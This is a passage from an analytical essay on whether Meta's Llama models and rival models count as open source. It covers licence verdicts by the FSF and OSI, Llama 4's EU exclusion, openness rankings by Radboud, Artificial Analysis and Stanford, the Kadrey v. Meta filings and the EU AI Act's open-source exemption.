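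Degrees of openness are more useful than a pass-or-fail definition to someone choosing between models that all fail, or all pass. A researcher who needs to inspect tuning data gains little from learning that neither Llama nor BLOOMZ meets the OSAID. Both approaches can be used, and the OSI itself says that others may demand more than its baseline. Open Future thought the main value of the OSAID was its clear stance on what is not open source AI, and wanted later work to look beyond developers' perspective.

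### The verdicts of early 2025

In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run, study, change and share software, published its review of the Llama 3.1 licence. Slashdot's *FSF* (2025) quotes the review's conclusion that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it". The Foundation objected that the licence gives Meta powers that belong to elected lawmakers. It added that the licence does not address the problems that machine learning raises for software freedom.

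The Foundation was applying its own standard of free software, not the OSI's definition of open source, but both rule out limits on what people may use a program for. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* gives the practical reason. A computer system may contain hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, people would have to check every list before starting a task. The GNU Project also thinks such bans don't work.

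A commenter on Slashdot defended the bans by arguing that if someone uses Llama to harass people, the victims will sue Meta because it has money, and the bans let Meta show that it never authorised the use. Another replied that the licence already requires users to obey the law and to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over their use of Llama. It does, but a harasser with no money couldn't cover those costs, so the bans may still give Meta some protection. That would be a sensible reason to have them, but it wouldn't make the licence free or open source.

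The OSI followed with *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. It endorsed the Foundation's evaluation and found that the Llama 3 licences fail points 5 and 6 of its original definition, as Llama 2's had. It also objected to a new clause excluding users in the European Union. The OSI said it did not need to invoke the OSAID. Critics in the argument about data who think the OSAID is far too lax, or should never have existed, can therefore still reject Meta's label under the older definition alone.

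The OSI also accused "a couple of individuals", whom it did not name, of supporting Meta's open-washing by mixing up their criticism of the OSAID with the dispute over Llama. This would be unfair to the OSAID's critics in general, since one of them, Schneier, had called Llama open source "in name only". The OSI claimed that all the restrictions from the earlier licences remained, although Meta had removed the ban on using Llama to improve other language models the previous July.

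## Llama 4, EU law and other measures, 2025 and 2026

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. Both are multimodal, meaning they take images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps the naming rule and the user limit from Llama 3.1 but changes the limit's reference month to March 2025.

With Llama 4, Meta changed its disclosures more than its terms. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry, Meta now describes its training data as a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with its chatbot. With Llama 2, it had stressed that none of the data came from its products. Meta offers only an assurance of quality about the tuning data. It published no preprint this time, and its code repository still contains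 only code for running the model. The assessors found the required information in the model card, an improvement on Llama 3.1's card, which had left out the training process.

The assessors also note that anyone who wants the weights must accept Meta's licence and provide a lot of personal information. Oddly for a European index, they don't mention that Meta refuses that licence to people in the EU.

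### The European exclusion

The Llama 4 licence grants "worldwide" rights and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the other party for Europeans. But the last lines of Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence incorporates by reference, withhold the rights to use, copy and modify any multimodal Llama 4 model from "an individual domiciled in" the European Union or a "company with a principal place of business" there. The restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains such a model.

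A firm based in Lyon can therefore subscribe to an American chatbot that runs on Llama 4, but it can't download the model to run its own chatbot, although an American firm with a branch in Lyon can. Under a literal reading of the clause, the Radboud researchers also have no licence to run Llama 4, which their index rates.

Meta introduced the exclusion in September 2024 with Llama 3.2, the first Llama models that could handle images. In July, it had said it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) works the same way, with a worldwide grant in the licence and the exclusion in the use policy. But Llama 3.2 also included two small text-only models, which Europeans were allowed to use.

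In its 2025 statement, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) described the clause as excluding users in the EU. This was too broad, since the clause did not affect text-only models or end users. But Llama 4 has no text-only version, so the description now fits European developers quite well. Refusing someone a licence because of where they live also breaches the OSI's ban on discrimination more clearly than the user limit did.

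### The August 2026 ranking

The European Open Source AI Index listed 123 entries on 27 August 2026. It shows no scores, but the entries are almost certainly ordered by score. The index's team wrote in 2025 that YuLan-Mini had overtaken BLOOMZ for "the second-place spot", and Lumo, which Dingemanse had identified as the least open assistant, comes last. Long runs of names in reverse alphabetical order, such as the twelve from XVERSE to BitNet in places 90 to 101, look like ties, so a gap of a few places may not reflect any difference in score.

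| Place | Model | Maker | Does the licence on the weights meet the OSI's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | BLOOMZ | BigScience | No, it bans listed uses |
| 4 | OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | Yes |
| 8 | Pythia | EleutherAI and Together | Yes |
| 16 | Omnilingual ASR | Meta | Yes |
| 17 | MobileLLM | Meta | No, it bans commercial use |
| 33 | Tülu | Allen Institute for AI | No, Llama's licence applies |
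| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta | No |
| 89 | Llama 3.1 | Meta | No |
| 96 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | Yes |
| 103 | Llama 2 | Meta | No |
| 112 | Llama 3.3 | Meta | No |
| 117 | Llama 3 | Meta | No |

Meta has two models near the top of the European Open Source AI Index. One is Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, which transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages. Meta's *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) page lists the model and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a collection of recordings in 348 languages under a Creative Commons licence. According to the index's *Omnilingual ASR* entry, Meta published the training code and documented it well, but the recordings are a small fraction of the training data. The entry also describes both licences as OSI-approved, but the Creative Commons licence is not. A speech recogniser is also an odd inclusion in a list of instruction-tuned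 generative models.

MobileLLM, a family of small reasoning models, ranks one place lower for almost the opposite reason, because Meta was open about the data but not about the licence. The paper *MobileLLM-R1* explains that the developers selected about 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) from open source datasets and resampled them into 4.2 trillion for training. The European Open Source AI Index's *MobileLLM* entry confirms that the model card lists the sources. But VentureBeat warned businesses that the licence prohibits commercial use of the model and its outputs. MobileLLM ranks 69 places above Llama 4, although no Llama licence since Llama 2 has been that restrictive.

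These two models make Llama's low rank look like Meta's choice. Meta can publish training code and list its data sources, but it has done neither for the models it promotes most.

Tülu's rank is harder to defend. The current version, which the Allen Institute made by tuning the largest Llama 3.1, ranks 56 places above Llama 3.1. The European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry credits the institute with describing its tuning data, releasing its code and publishing a peer-reviewed paper. That work is real, but the same entry calls the base model "entirely undocumented", and Meta's licence still applies. OpenChat, which its makers built on a small Llama 3, ranks 91 places above Llama 3. Developers who built on Llama already avoided most of the penalty for Meta's secrecy in the older table, and they seem to do so in the new ranking too.

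### A permissive licence without the data

Mistral Large 3 is the reverse of MobileLLM because its licence is permissive but its training data is secret. The French company Mistral AI released the 675-billion-parameter model on 2 December 2025 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose, in any country and at any scale. Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing the same day for releasing the weights without the training data. Liesenfeld also argued that Mistral "sucks the oxygen out of the room" for smaller and more open projects such as the Swiss Apertus models, which rank second in the index. The secrecy looked worse because Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter in favour of open data.

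Liesenfeld has a good case against the label. Without a description of the data, Mistral Large 3 fails the OSI's definition of open source AI, even though its licence is fine. But he overstates the problem when he claims that performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible without documented data. Anyone can test downloaded weights, even if they can't rule out that the test questions were in the training data.

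The ranking seems a poor guide for the firm in Lyon, which is allowed to run, modify and sell Mistral Large 3, ranked 96th, but not to download Llama 4, ranked 86th. The two probably sit in neighbouring groups of tied models, which would mean they are rated nearly equal because both companies hide their data. That rating is reasonable for a researcher who wants to audit a model, but it doesn't help a firm that wants to deploy one.

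### Two other measures

Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking company, launched its own openness index on 1 December 2025. The index gives zero to three points for each of six components: access to the weights, the licence on the weights, access to the data, the licence on the data, disclosure of the method and disclosure of the training code. It then converts the total out of 18 to a score out of 100. OLMo 3 leads with 16 points, a score of 89, having lost two points for the licence on its data.

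In its published scoring examples, Artificial Analysis gives Llama 3.3 three points for access to its weights, one for its licence, one for describing its data and two for describing its method, for a total of at least 7 points, or 39 out of 100. This is higher than the scores in the older Radboud table, where Llama 3 got 18 per cent of the available points and Llama 3.1 got 29 per cent. Artificial Analysis bases a third of its points on whether people can get and use the weights, which favours Llama.

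Its licence scale is a poor guide to open source, though. A model gets one point if the licence allows commercial use but requires attribution, two if it requires none, and three if there are no meaningful limits. Llama's licence gets one point because it requires attribution. A licence without that requirement could get two points even if it had "other limitations", such as a list of banned uses. The OSI, by contrast, allows open source licences to require attribution but not to restrict use.

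Artificial Analysis has the stronger case on one point, whether Meta disclosed anything about the data for Llama 3. The Radboud assessors write in the European Open Source AI Index entry for Llama 3.1 that the technical report contains no details about training data, but Meta's report explains how the company filtered web pages and gives the rough mix as half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in other languages. "None" is therefore wrong, although "partial" would be generous under the Radboud rules because the report names almost no sources.

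Artificial Analysis also deals better with models like Tülu. Its *Openness Index Methodology* lets a base model's licence and disclosure gaps hold down the score of any model built on it.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a yearly transparency index that scores companies, including those that release no weights, on what they tell the public. CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives Meta a point for Llama 4's open weights because the request form "does not seem to substantially restrict access". Meta loses no points for the EU exclusion, because Stanford accepts geographic restrictions if the company discloses them.

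Meta met five of the 20 indicators on data. It disclosed how it gathers data, how websites can block its crawler, which of its products supplied data, how it informs users of those products, and how much data it used (about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick). It didn't name its main public datasets or licensed sources, explain how it filtered the data, or state which languages the data contains. It also failed an indicator, taken by Stanford from the OSI's definition for AI, that requires a list of all the public and obtainable training data. Meta didn't get the point for code because it withheld the training code.

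Stanford finds the same gaps as Radboud, although it uses a different method and is not concerned with the term "open source". This agreement matters because the Radboud ratings depend on the judgement of a small team with strong opinions about Meta.

### What the court record shows about Meta's data

In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accused Meta of keeping its account of Llama's training data vague to limit its legal exposure. They were guessing at the time, but filings in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit that a group of authors brought in California in 2023, have since provided evidence. Internal messages that became public in early 2025 show that Meta's staff took books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works, to train Llama. One memo proposed precautions for using LibGen, including not disclosing that Meta had used it. The memo also warned that press coverage could weaken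 Meta's position with regulators.

This supports the charge for one important dataset, but it doesn't show that legal risk explains everything Meta withholds. Fear of a copyright suit is no reason to keep the training code private, for example, and Meta may just not want competitors to copy its training methods.

In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training Llama on the authors' books was fair use. He thought the authors had made the wrong arguments and brought too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books, and he stressed that the decision did not make Meta's practice lawful in general. Other authors could still sue with a better case, so Meta's lawyers still have a reason to prefer silence.

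### The exemption in the AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open source licence that permits access, use, modification and distribution, and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. Developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

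The Radboud team complains on the European Open Source AI Index website that the Act "neither defines openness nor specifies how open-source licenses relate to openness". The complaint is a little unfair, since Article 53 names the permissions a licence must give, but the article left open how many restrictions a licence could contain. The European Commission addressed that question in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Under these guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open source if it limits people to research or non-commercial use, or restricts use above a certain number of users. A developer may ban some uses for safety, provided the bans are proportionate and do not discriminate.

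Llama fails this test because of its user limit, regardless of its list of banned uses. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, state that neither the EU nor the OSI recognises Llama 2 as open source. That is right in substance, although the EU's position is inferred by applying a general rule to Meta's licence. The Commission's rule is also looser than the OSI's. BLOOMZ's licence might well pass it, since its bans aim to prevent harm. Allowing such bans is close to what Tarkowski had proposed in 2023.

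The exemption may matter less to Meta than the argument about it suggests, because it doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1, so that model could not have qualified under any licence. It is less clear whether the Llama 4 models exceed the threshold. A common estimate multiplies the parameters active at any one time by the number of training tokens and by six. For Scout, with 17 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10^24, below the threshold. But the estimate leaves out the computation for Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used to help train Scout and Maverick.

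The guidelines exclude Llama from the open-source exemption, but a company that releases its model weights under Apache 2.0 can still qualify without releasing its training data, as long as it publishes the required summary of that data and its model stays below the systemic-risk threshold. The index's founders at Radboud University had feared largely this outcome.

### Users who don't mind

Many people who run these models care little about any of this. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

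They found two kinds of "purists". Some called a model open source only if its makers released the data and code needed to rebuild it. Others thought open code for running a model was enough, reasoning from software licences that a program can be open source even if its icons are not. But many members were "pragmatists", who valued whatever they could use. They argued that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with its weights. They also pointed out that Meta's commercial limits would never affect most people. They knew that Meta had business reasons for releasing Llama but didn't hold this against the company, and one asked critics to be "at least a bit more grateful".

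This is decent evidence that Meta's label did not mislead Llama's most committed users, but it isn't evidence about users in general, because Lee and colleagues sampled the most-commented threads on a forum named after Llama. The posts also predate Llama 4, the first generation of models that the licence closed entirely to European hobbyists. Forum members prized "uncensored" versions of models, but making one from Llama 4 breaks Meta's rules, which forbid users to remove "usage restrictions or other safety measures".

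The pragmatists are right that Llama is useful, and the Radboud researchers and the OSI need not deny it. People can be grateful for free weights and still call them open weights rather than open source. Open-washing harms regulators who might grant an exemption, buyers who don't read licences, and developers who publish everything and get less attention for it.

### Meta in 2026

OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) reviews the three years since Llama 2, which it calls "never open source but open innovation", and says that people now talk less of open source models and more of open weights. OpenUK welcomed Llama 2 in 2023. It now thinks rating a model's components separately, as Radboud and Stanford do, is probably better than using a single definition. It also says the OSI's definition for AI "did not gain support", which is too harsh given the definition's list of endorsements.

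Meta has kept using the older term, "open source", at least where it fits. Its announcement of Omnilingual ASR, as quoted by VentureBeat, used the phrase "open sourcing these models and dataset", which was accurate for the weights and code. The company has become more guarded about its most capable models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, a year after his letter had presented open source as the way forward for AI.

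Meta's developer site now lists Muse Spark 1.2, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Glimmer ahead of Llama 4 and Llama 3, and promotes the Muse models alongside a coding tool and an API. None of the Muse models was in the Radboud index in August 2026, either because the index's small team had not yet assessed them or because Meta was not calling them open.
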